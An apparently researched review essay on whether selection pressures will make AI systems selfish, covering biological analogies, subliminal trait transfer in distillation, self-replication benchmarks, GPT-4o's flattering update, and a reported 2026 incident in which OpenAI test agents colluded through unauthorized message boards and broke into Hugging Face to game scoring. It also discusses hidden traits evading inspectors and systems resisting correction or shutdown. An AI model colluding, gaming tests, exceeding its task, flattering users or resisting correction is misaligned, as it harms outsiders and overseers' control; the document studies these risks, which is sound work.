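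Competition between groups could favour cooperation among the AI systems inside each company. Whether that competition protects people depends on whether groups that include people do better than groups that don't. Suppose two firms each have AI systems that produce 100 units a year, and one also employs people who add 5 units and are paid 10. That firm has 95 units to reinvest and its rival has 100, so the rival grows faster, however well the staff and the AI systems work together. If the staff added 15 units, their firm would have 105 to reinvest and would grow faster. Hendrycks also warns that selection between groups can make their members vicious towards outsiders, as chimpanzees are towards other troops, and people might be the outsiders.

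Another hope is that AI systems will become more moral as they become more intelligent. According to Hendrycks, this would protect people only if reasoning can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and AI systems act on them. A system that tried to maximize total pleasure, for example, might replace people with digital minds that use less space and energy. Even if each of the three conditions had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be only about one in three.

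### Livestock and wild animals

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfish systems will follow. Cattle breeding meets the same conditions. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, although this largely determines which traits spread. For example, breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, but then makes predictions that hold only for blind selection, which no intelligent agent directs.

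In their view, animals are domesticated if people control their reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most choose their own mates. AI systems have so far been domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. AI development also differs from evolution in the wild because developers borrow ideas from competitors and can redesign a system in one large step. Domesticated systems aren't necessarily safe, though. Breeders have produced vicious dogs, and an army could select AI systems for killing.

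Hendrycks had partly anticipated this objection. He argued that the distinction between natural and artificial selection matters little because developers choose whatever keeps them competitive. Artificial selection can also produce unwanted traits, such as bullying among laying hens or wrong answers in Pilgrim's market with a per-token charge. In both cases, people controlled reproduction but rewarded something other than what a farmer or customer would want overall.

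Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can reward safety too. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and they also face regulators and lawsuits. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has many more uses than aircraft or reactors, and that engineers understand it less well. But plant breeders guided selection for centuries without understanding genes, although they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. The comparison with airlines is most reassuring when failures are visible and harm the customers, because a company whose AI system quietly deceives other people on its customers' behalf might not lose any business.

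A system that understood how people were selecting it might also hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich object that this explanation assumes the system is already selfish. They add that natural selection would be responsible only if selfishness built up over many generations without designers effectively opposing it. But selection always begins with existing variation, which could come from an accident of training.

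Suppose 1% of systems have a hidden selfish trait that makes them multiply 5% faster than the others in each round of copying. If inspectors never detect it, 57% of systems will have the trait after 100 rounds. If inspectors remove 5% of its carriers in every round, the trait slowly declines, because 1.05 × 0.95 is just under 1. Even weak inspection can therefore stop the trait from spreading when its advantage is small, provided carriers don't become better at hiding.

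### Breeding for intelligence

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they "went feral" and began to copy themselves and compete without human supervision. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in *PNAS* in April 2026 that this could happen to systems people had bred. They distinguished a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which success in an open environment determines which systems multiply. They argued that selection in an ecosystem reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs.

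The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, summarizes the paper in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. The summary explains why the example of livestock doesn't reassure the three authors. Farmers have selected for traits that don't weaken their control over animals' reproduction. Breeding cows to give more milk, for example, doesn't make them better at escaping. Developers, however, select AI systems for intelligence, which could help a system deceive people and escape.

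Müller and his coauthors also warn that any imperfect control over reproduction favours whatever can evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. A system does not have to be smarter than people to harm them, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

A single escape could matter a great deal, because if the escaped copy and its descendants doubled in number every day, there would be more than a million of them after 20 days. But bacteria evolve resistance so readily because huge numbers of them mutate and are repeatedly exposed to the same drugs. If developers ran only a few copies of a system and prevented them from changing, selection would have little variation to act on, and an escape would depend more on the abilities the system already had.

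Boudry replied in *PNAS* in July 2026, and the three authors answered him. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, cite both Boudry's reply and the original paper in a wider discussion of whether people will continue to direct AI evolution. Livestock breeding can't settle that question, because no farmer has had to control animals that understood the breeding programme.

### Usefulness, survival and the meaning of "selfish"

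In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that selection for usefulness has left language models without a survival drive. Organisms must constantly feed and repair themselves, and natural selection has given them sensations such as pain to guide them. A language model produces answers for other people and takes its goals from their requests. Heylighen writes that it would simply stop if its electricity failed. He expects selection for usefulness to make models submissive, and his main worry about submissive models is that they will flatter users and confirm their delusions.

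Without a survival drive, these systems wouldn't have survival as a final goal, but they could still pursue it as a means, like Omohundro's chess robot. Heylighen rejects this argument as well, because no computer could work out the value of every possible outcome in an open world. But a system doesn't have to do that to infer that it can't finish a task while switched off. He also believes that models absorb human values from their training text. People who feared death and competed for status wrote much of that text, so a model might pick up those values even if selection had never favoured them.

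Some of the disagreement is about what "selfish" means. Hendrycks expects AI systems to flatter people and would call this selfish because it helps the systems spread. Heylighen considers it the opposite of selfish because the system is trying to please its user. Boudry and Friederich would call a self-aware AI system selfish only if its own continued existence was one of its unconditional goals.

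Under a definition based only on spreading information, even a cocker spaniel could count as selfish, since its floppy ears lead people to breed more spaniels. Boudry and Friederich accept that one could describe the dog's genes this way, but they think it explains very little. A broader definition makes it easier to show that selection favours selfishness, but we then learn less about whether selfish systems will cooperate with people, since spaniels could count as selfish and they get on with people very well. Hendrycks's definition usually involves harm to others, but he would still need to show that AI systems will spread by harming people rather than by serving them.

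Ramsey and Tao argued in *Philosophy of Science* in 2026 that selfishness is not the source of the danger. One of Hendrycks's own examples, AI systems putting people out of work, fits this view because a system can do this without having a selfish goal.

Whether breeding counts as natural selection is also a question about words, as Boudry and Friederich point out. Other disagreements are factual and would remain even if everyone used the same definitions:

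- How free are developers to reject a system that is profitable but dangerous?
- How often can inspectors detect traits that a system hides?
- Does selection for intelligence make systems harder to control?
- How long will AI systems gain more from cooperating with people than they lose by it?
- Will systems without a survival drive still protect themselves in order to achieve other goals?

### When AI systems direct their own evolution

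Boudry and Friederich argue that even AI systems beyond human control might not undergo blind selection, because they could plan their own evolution. Lo and Zhao use a model to compare this kind of planning with two other ways of adapting.

In each generation of the model, every individual takes one of two actions, and only those whose action suits the current conditions reproduce. If the first action succeeds 80% of the time, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 80% of its members take it. If all of its members took that action, the lineage would die out the first time the action failed.

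Suppose the first action used to succeed half the time and now succeeds 80% of the time. Nearly everyone still takes it with a probability of 50%, so the population has to close a gap of 30 percentage points. In Darwinian evolution, each lineage's behaviour is fixed, and the population adapts only as a rare lineage that already has the right behaviour spreads. That lineage's average advantage in logarithmic growth per generation is

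0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.193

In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In agent-directed evolution, they also decide how many variants of their behaviour to create in each generation, try them and keep the best one. The table gives rough estimates from the model's equations.

| Type of adaptation | Assumption | Generations to close 90% of the gap |
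|---|---|---|
| **Darwinian** | One individual in a million already has the right behaviour | 83 |
| **Lamarckian** | Learning closes 20% of the remaining gap each generation | 11 |
| **Agent-directed** | The same learning, plus ten variants that each close a random share of up to half the gap | 3 |

These estimates depend on how well individuals learn and search. Lo and Zhao assume that every variant moves in the right direction, and they leave out mutation, which could introduce the right behaviour into a population that lacked it.

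Even if self-directed evolution isn't blind, foresight doesn't make it safe, because adapting faster is a disadvantage when the target is wrong. Suppose the best value is to take the first action 80% of the time, but the evaluator that chooses between variants gives its highest scores to agents that take it 30% of the time. Agents that start at 50% will move towards 30%, away from the best value, while their scores keep improving, and trying more variants will only get them there sooner.

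Lo and Zhao find that natural selection can eventually correct such a mistake, though perhaps slowly, because lineages whose behaviour is better for their own growth still multiply faster. The correction would help people only if the fastest-growing AI systems also served people well.

### A joint human-AI individual

These arguments mostly treat AI systems and people as separate populations. In 2025 Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked in *PNAS* whether the two could become a single evolutionary individual, as separate microbes once did when they formed complex cells. Rainey's later paper, *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes three ways in which this might begin:

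1. AI systems that don't reproduce could become so important to human life that people's reproductive success depended on how well they worked with them. This would change human evolution, but wouldn't by itself create a new individual.
2. AI systems that do reproduce could form partnerships with people. Each side might still evolve in ways that harmed the other, so the partnership would need some way to deal with cheats.
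3. Children could inherit AI systems derived from their parents' systems. Families whose systems served them well might then leave more descendants, and selection would act on the person and the AI system together.

Companies might go through a similar change. They already compete, but they don't usually produce offspring that resemble them. If an AI system stored a company's routines and knowledge, someone could copy it to a new place, where it would recruit staff and create a company much like the first.

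A shared reproductive fate could give an AI system a reason to keep its human partner alive even if b is very small, but it wouldn't ensure that the person remained in charge. When microbes merged to form complex cells, one partner gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, and that having created AI would not protect them.

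The partnership would also be unstable if the AI system could reproduce without its human partner. Mitochondria pass to the next generation only when the organism reproduces, but software can copy itself at any time. A system that spread mainly by copying itself to other computers could keep spreading even if the family that inherited it died out, much as the dog tumour has outlived the dog in which it began.

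## What has been observed in deployed AI systems

Deployed AI systems vary, pass on some of their traits and multiply at different rates, so they meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection at least loosely. People still do nearly all the copying, and researchers know much more about how models differ than about why some spread.

### Variation between models and between copies

A large population of AI agents can have very little variety. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If these agents each run one of a few versions of the same model, they differ mainly in their instructions and notes, like the agents in Pilgrim's simulated market.

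Models from different developers vary more. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested 13 models from ten companies. Those whose size was public had between 27 billion and a trillion parameters. Other people then modify models that companies release openly. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Many were compressed versions of other models or fine-tunes, which are models trained further for a particular purpose.

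These models form family trees. One language model from IBM had 146 descendants over five generations, but only two of its 18 direct children, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own. Models therefore leave very different numbers of offspring, although we can't tell from the family tree which traits made the difference. Which model is most successful also depends on how success is measured. The most downloaded model on the site detects explicit images, while an image generator called FLUX.1-dev has the most children.

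### Family resemblance on Hugging Face

Laufer and his coauthors compared the short descriptions that Hugging Face stores for each model, which list details such as licence, languages and task. Models from the same family had more similar descriptions than models picked at random. But two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If the differences came from random copying errors, each fine-tune would resemble the parent more, because the two would usually have different errors. It seems that developers tend to make the same changes when they adapt a model.

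Of 320,065 child models, 15% had a different licence from their parent, and most of the changes were from restrictive or commercial licences to more permissive ones. Fine-tunes also tended to list fewer languages than their parents, often only English. Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressures or developers' habits may explain these trends.

Such a trend can occur without any type of model multiplying faster. Suppose half of all models have a restrictive licence, every model has two children, and a fifth of the restrictive models' children switch to a permissive licence. The restrictive share falls from 50% to 40% in one generation. If we treat each model as a group of one, the whole decline appears in the Price equation's last term, which measures how children differ from their parents. The covariance between licence and number of children is zero because every model has two. To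 find selection in the Hugging Face data, researchers would have to check whether models with permissive licences have more children.

The descriptions also reveal little about behaviour. Developers often generate them automatically, and a model whose documentation lists only English may still understand French. Experiments on training data provide better evidence that models inherit behaviour.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

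In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes this as one of the most widely used techniques for developing language models, both to pass abilities from one generation to the next and to make smaller versions of large models. Students can also pick up unintended traits from their teachers.

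In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a language model can pass on a preference through training data that doesn't mention it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

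The researchers also used a teacher that had become hostile to people after training on insecure computer code, and they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its answers. The students still gave harmful or hostile replies to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect mathematically. If teacher and student start with the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs, whatever they are about, can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's and generally moves them closer. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student were different models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still lists this as a limit on subliminal learning, but later evidence contradicts it.

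In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment with small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median increase among those students.

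| Teacher and student | Students above all controls | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Same Pythia model** | 97% | 35.3 |
| **Pythia models with the same starting weights but different data order** | 47% | 6.0 |
| **Pythia models with different starting weights and data order** | 19% | 0.8 |
| **Same OLMo model** | 86% | 9.6 |
| **One Pythia and one OLMo model** | 14% | 2.5 |

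Inheritance was therefore strong within a lineage and weak between lineages. These percentages come from runs with many different training settings, so they don't measure how often the effect occurs in ordinary development.

Part of the signal was simply how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, while OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%. In a different kind of distillation, teachers with similar preferences passed on very different amounts, depending on where the preference had appeared in their training documents. Tests of a teacher's behaviour therefore only imperfectly predict what its students will inherit.

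Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. Tang and her coauthors did transfer a preference when training all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA can't be necessary in every case, though the two teams used different models.

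Nief's team also found that an inherited trait may appear only in certain circumstances. Before training, a model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After it trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, this rose to 50.4% with the system prompt used in training, but only to 12.9% with no system prompt, so an inspector who used the wrong prompt could easily miss the trait.

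Evolution by natural selection usually takes many generations, while experiments on subliminal learning typically cover a single round of distillation. If each round passed on 60% of a teacher's extra preference for owls, 8% of it would remain after five rounds, compared with 77% if each round passed on 95%. Without measuring this loss, we can't say whether a hidden trait would last long enough for selection to have much effect on it.

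### Models that help build their successors

Models increasingly do some of the work of developing later models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, presents an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude performs. According to Raj, Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means Claude can complete most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the measured work but did none of it fully autonomously.

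IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude studied how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Anthropic was therefore reporting on itself, using ratings from its own model. A constant tendency to overrate Claude could make the 26% figure too high, but would not easily explain such a large rise since February.

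The index measures who does the work and doesn't show that new models inherit anything from Claude. If Claude writes a program exactly as a researcher specified it, the next model should turn out much the same as if a person had written the program. Claude's own traits are more likely to pass on when it writes training examples or grades a new model's answers. Anthropic monitors its agents' actions and blocks about one in 47,000, but a monitor that looks for dangerous actions would probably not detect a preference for owls in a list of numbers.

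### Which models people keep

Companies decide which models to release and when to retire them, but users' reactions can affect these decisions. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Its training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a trial before the release, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

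The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later, and said the new reward had weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting flattery. Training on a score had made the model more flattering, and a favourable trial then helped that version replace the old one. The public reaction quickly led to a reversal, as we might expect when a fault is obvious to customers, but a slight increase in flattery might have gone unnoticed and stayed.

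In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some compared it to losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

Users' attachment kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. OpenAI also said that people's fondness for the model's warmth had influenced the design of later versions. A trait can therefore spread because designers copy it, even if the model that first had it disappears. GPT-4o didn't need to value its own survival for this to happen.

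These events show that approval and attachment can affect which models people keep, but not how much they usually matter compared with price, speed or ability. Researchers could estimate this by checking across many models whether those that users were fond of lasted longer than equally capable ones that users liked less.

### Tests of self-replication

The breeder scenario depends on people controlling which systems multiply, so several organizations test whether AI systems can copy themselves. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) developed *RepliBench*, a set of tests covering four abilities that a system would need in order to spread: obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of a secure system, starting copies on new computers, and keeping them running.

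RepliBench tested five models on 86 tasks. The models could do many parts of self-replication but struggled to pass identity checks or set up copies that would last. The benchmark's developers concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving rapidly.

In the strongest results, a model passed if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model that completes a task only 7% of the time has about an even chance of passing. A system would also have to complete all the stages in order, and if it had a 60% chance of success at each of four stages, it would do so only 13% of the time. At that rate, for the number of copies to grow, each copy would need to make about eight attempts on average before someone shut it down.

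According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, these tests differ from real conditions because they take place in a sealed environment, often with simulated payment companies and cloud providers, and test separate skills instead of the whole process. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that scores for self-replication have risen fast. A high score would still not mean that a system could spread on the internet, where real companies check customers' identities and computer owners try to remove intruders.

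The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk report of February 2026, by Liu and colleagues, defines self-replication as putting a complete, working copy on another machine without human supervision. Its latest version adds a scenario in which a model has limited resources and faces repeated threats of termination. A model that copies itself in this scenario might want to survive for its own sake, or it might be trying to finish its task, which is the same reason Omohundro's chess robot would resist being switched off. Researchers could help separate these explanations by repeating the threat after the model has finished all its tasks.

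For the same report, researchers also monitored agents in a real setting, a social network for AI agents called Moltbook, to see whether absorbing what other agents wrote made them less safe. The researchers concluded that taking part may not have this effect.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computer systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. Both organizations study risks from AI.

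OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many of the tasks were impossible under the rules. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They mainly hoped to learn how the test was scored so they could pass off their cheating as legitimate work. They also wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained their answers.

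The agents cooperated in the sense used in the donation game. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing the test but give the others useful information. The loss was often small, because the organizers looked for agents that had little time left or thought they had already disqualified themselves. Suppose such an agent has a 5% chance of passing, and its experiment raises the chances of 300 others by 0.1 percentage points each. The agent gives up 0.05 expected passes and the others gain 0.3, six times as much.

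This cooperation harmed Hugging Face. During the main part of the attack, over 90% of the agents using the message board joined in. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. As with the Ngogo chimpanzees, their willingness to help each other did not protect outsiders.

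The investigation had limits. It lasted six days, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the enormous records, and they found that it often adopted the attackers' point of view too readily.

### Why the attack doesn't show selection

Hendrycks predicted that AI systems would cooperate with each other against people's interests, and the attack fits that prediction. The attack is much weaker evidence for his explanation that natural selection produces such systems. OpenAI started all the agents, and joining the attack didn't give an agent more copies. The number of attackers grew because more agents found the message board and joined in.

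There was also little inherited variation for selection to act on. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Kin selection could explain why these near-identical agents helped each other only if helpful lineages had out-multiplied unhelpful ones, and the investigation found no such history.

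Training is a more likely source of the behaviour. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations. OpenAI has also said agents were using unauthorized message boards during training from May onwards. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants such investigations to answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Wijk and his coauthors didn't study that question. If training did reward the misbehaviour, the process would have been training on a score, not selection between agents.

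The agents' habits come closer to meeting Lewontin's conditions than the agents themselves do. One agent created a personal inbox for messages, and others copied the idea. After impersonation became a concern, at least 19 agents adopted a method of signing messages to prove who wrote them, and agents that found the board later adopted it too. These habits varied, spread by imitation and caught on to different degrees. But some agents seem to have invented the inbox independently, and a habit can also spread by chance. To show that selection occurred, researchers would need to compare how quickly useful and useless habits spread among agents that had seen both.

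## What selection implies for the design of AI goals

The agents that attacked Hugging Face probably learned their habits in training, so developers still have much influence over how AI systems behave. If these systems later multiply and compete with less supervision, selection could undo some of the developers' work. Proposals for responding range from allowing selection to continue without intervention to ending competition altogether.

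### Trusting selection to produce benevolence

The forum essay *Make Superintelligence Loving* starts from a premise close to Berglas's, that selection will make any superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people) self-interested. The essay suggests that this self-interest could still be generous. Over very long periods, an agent's hardware, software and tasks may all change while it keeps striving to survive. An agent that noticed this might identify with everything that strives to survive, including people. It would also have a practical reason to protect other species, since they could carry life on if a catastrophe destroyed all the machines, as small mammals did after an asteroid killed the dinosaurs. The essay concedes that ruthless systems might win at first, so it advises developers to encourage early systems to think centuries ahead.

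The benefit of this insurance comes too late for selection to favour it. The mammals that outlived the dinosaurs passed on their own traits, not the dinosaurs'. Similarly, a benefit that arrives only after every machine that protects other species has gone can't help that habit spread. Other species might also help machines that are still running, but ruthless machines would share that benefit without protecting those species. Thinking ahead doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent can be patient in pursuing any goal, like the patient stamp collectors, who wait 500 periods and still want only stamps.

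One reader of the essay pointed out that a superintelligence could love all life and still replace people. It might prefer insects if it counted individuals, or more machines like itself if it counted intelligence. Another reader suggested that it could respect the autonomy of minds that already exist, which might take only a token share of its resources. The essay's author replied that any definition of love would stop binding the system as it evolved, so long-term thinking had to come first. If so, people could rely on an AI system's love only if loving them happened to help it survive.

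*Morality as Cooperation Part III*, the last part of a longer essay, relies on mutual benefit instead. It treats moral rules as rules that help a group cooperate, so agents that need each other should be able to work out rules that protect them all. One way this can fail, according to the essay, is that one side has little to offer. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns could survive with little foreign trade, and a self-sufficient AI population might need people just as little. The essay expects cooperation to last while people provide something valuable, such as maintaining data centres, and the danger to rise sharply if their share of the economy falls too low. It compares people in that position to the inhabitants of the Americas when European settlers arrived, and to wild animals today. It leaves open who should count as a member of the group, and acknowledges that it can't derive an answer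 from first principles.

Even a useful partner may be worth less than the resources it uses. Suppose an AI system gains 3 units of electricity a day by trading with a town that uses 10. If the system took the town's supply, it would gain 10 units a day but lose the 3 from trade, for a net gain of 7. Trade therefore protects the town only if seizing and holding the supply would use more than 7 units a day.

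Some comparisons with biology are more hopeful. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* describes mutualism, in which each species benefits the other, as one way for people and AI systems to coexist. Boudry notes in *What Does AI Want?* that parasites almost never kill off their host populations and that viruses often become less lethal. But a virus that destroyed its last host would die out, whereas AI systems that could run their own power stations and factories would survive without people.

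### Goals that can wait and goals that last

Developers could give AI systems the final goals that selection favors, such as survival and resources, much as Mijic proposed for people, but these goals give the systems no reason to look after anyone else. A more promising approach is to choose goals that put a system at little disadvantage against its rivals. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption suggests that a system that can wait for what it wants can grow as fast as its rivals in the meantime.

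A patient agent also has to keep its goal while it waits. With copying errors of 0.1% a period, 39% of the patient collectors' lineage lost its goal in 500 periods. Suppose each agent instead stores its goal three times, follows the majority and repairs any copy that differs. It then loses its goal only if at least two copies go wrong in the same period. If errors are independent, the chance of this is about three in a million each period, and only 0.15% of the lineage loses its goal in 500 periods.

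Caring for people is one of the goals that can't easily be postponed. A system that spent 1% of its capital on people every period would fall behind like the impatient collectors. One that spent only 0.01% every period would, after 500 periods, have 95% as much capital as a rival that spent nothing. Patience therefore does little for systems that look after people now, but they could remain competitive for a long time if this took only a tiny share of their resources.

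The main objection to preserving goals is that the same safeguards would preserve mistaken ones. A system that treated every change to its goals as an error might resist a correction like OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering version of GPT-4o, much as Omohundro's robot would resist being reprogrammed. Patience would make the mistake harder to notice, because a system with a harmful goal could behave exactly like one with a good goal until it no longer gained by waiting. By then, people might be unable to correct it.

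A system could instead distinguish accidental changes from authorized ones. For example, it might repair copying errors automatically but accept a new goal if three of five named people approved it. Someone could bribe or threaten those people, and a capable system whose goals conflicted with a correction might try to persuade them to reject it. In an open environment, selection could also favour systems that refused corrections, because a correction requiring more spending on safety would slow down only the systems that accepted it. Authorized correction is therefore much safer while people still decide which systems get copied.

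### Cooperative dispositions that others can check

In some of the economists' models, altruists do better than selfish agents because others can see what they want. Programs that read each other's code can also cooperate even if they meet only once. Developers might therefore build AI systems that cooperate and let others verify this, so that being trustworthy gets them better partners.

Imitators would try to pass the same checks. Suppose nearly everyone in the donation game is a cooperator who helps only partners that pass a test, and a few imitators take the test but never help. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators earn 2 if they always pass. Imitators earn 3 times their chance of passing, so the test must catch more than a third of them to keep them from outearning cooperators. If the test also wrongly fails 20% of cooperators, cooperators earn 1.6, and the test must catch more than 47%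 of imitators.

A test that meets this standard today may soon stop meeting it, because imitators that pass will multiply. Inspectors could keep changing the tests and hide some from developers. Reading the code helps much less with a language model than with a short program, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can interpret just by reading them. A digital signature can prove which model is running but doesn't show how it will behave. A model's behaviour in one setting may also be a poor guide to its behaviour in another, as with the model whose fondness for wolves appeared mainly under one system prompt.

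People may be especially easy to fool. *Morality as Cooperation Part III* warns that an AI system could learn to recognize and evoke emotions without feeling empathy, and use this to manipulate people. The essay discusses building empathy into AI systems, but predicts that variants that lose it would outcompete the rest. Its partial answer is that empathy has lasted among people, perhaps because most people avoid or punish those they can identify as lacking it.

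Boudry doubts that today's models deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth's false markings help its genes spread, but he argues that a deployed model's future doesn't depend on how well it deceives. If he is right, selection isn't yet producing skilled imitators. But OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o partly because users in a trial liked it, so pleasing people can sometimes help a version spread. A false answer also harms the person who relies on it, whether or not it helps the model spread.

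Checks that help AI systems trust each other may not protect anyone else. Signed messages may have helped the agents that attacked Hugging Face trust each other, but that did not protect the company. For people, the more important test is how a system treats those who can't reward or punish it.

### When every system is aligned and the group still fails

Safe individual systems don't guarantee a safe population. Lewis Hammond and colleagues made this case in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation that distinguishes three kinds of failure:

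- **Miscoordination:** agents want the same thing but fail to achieve it together. Two self-driving cars might both try to make way for an ambulance and block it, because one learned to pull over to the left and the other to the right.
- **Conflict:** agents have different goals and end up worse off than they could have been. Two assistants that each serve their own user perfectly would both defect in the donation game, leaving the users with 0 each instead of 2.
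- **Collusion:** agents cooperate when people would prefer them to compete, as when sellers keep prices high.

The report lists selection pressures as one of seven factors that make these failures more likely. In the example of the two assistants, the developers have succeeded by the usual standard, since each assistant does what is best for its user. An assistant that gave some weight to the other user's interests would avoid the conflict, but its own user might switch to a less considerate assistant, as users did in the simulations by Willis and colleagues. A considerate assistant could disappear this way without changing its goals.

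Contracts and mediators can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish agents, as they did in *CoopEval*. The rules also have to protect people outside the agreement, because a contract that keeps two sellers from undercutting each other helps the sellers but hurts their customers.

### Keeping copying under human control

If selection between systems is the danger, people could keep control of which systems multiply. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose restricting replication, treating variants of models as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception and escape no longer give systems an advantage. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want centralized human control over reproduction that is "absolute and complete".

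Imperfect control can be enough to contain a program that never changes. Suppose each escaped copy makes 0.8 further copies on average before someone shuts it down. Each escape then produces an average of five copies, including the first, before the line dies out. If each copy made 1.1 others, the number of copies could keep growing. But a copy may change. A thousand escapes at the lower rate would produce about 5,000 copies. If one copy in 10,000 carried a change that pushed its rate above 1, the chance of at least one such copy appearing would be 39%.

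Models that anyone can download are a larger gap. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy, and people make many variants, as the 1.86 million models in the Hugging Face study show. Absolute control would therefore require ending the open release of any model that can spread by itself, which would also deny researchers and small companies the benefits of using it freely.

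Boudry partly agrees with this programme. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he repeats that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. But he considers current AI systems domesticated, and he warns that excessive caution also does harm. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel pollution, and he criticizes countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots when COVID caused far more of them.

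Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that when the possible harm includes the collapse of society, regulators should plan for the worst outcome experts consider possible. They also cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but think the abilities could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

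They add that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because evaluators can test only how a complex system behaves and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. If a model fails once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have only about a 10% chance of revealing the fault, yet at a million uses a day the model would fail about ten times daily. Boudry replies that dog breeders worked under the same limitation. But a hidden fault in a popular model is present in every copy from the day of its release, whereas a fault in one dog at first affects only one household.

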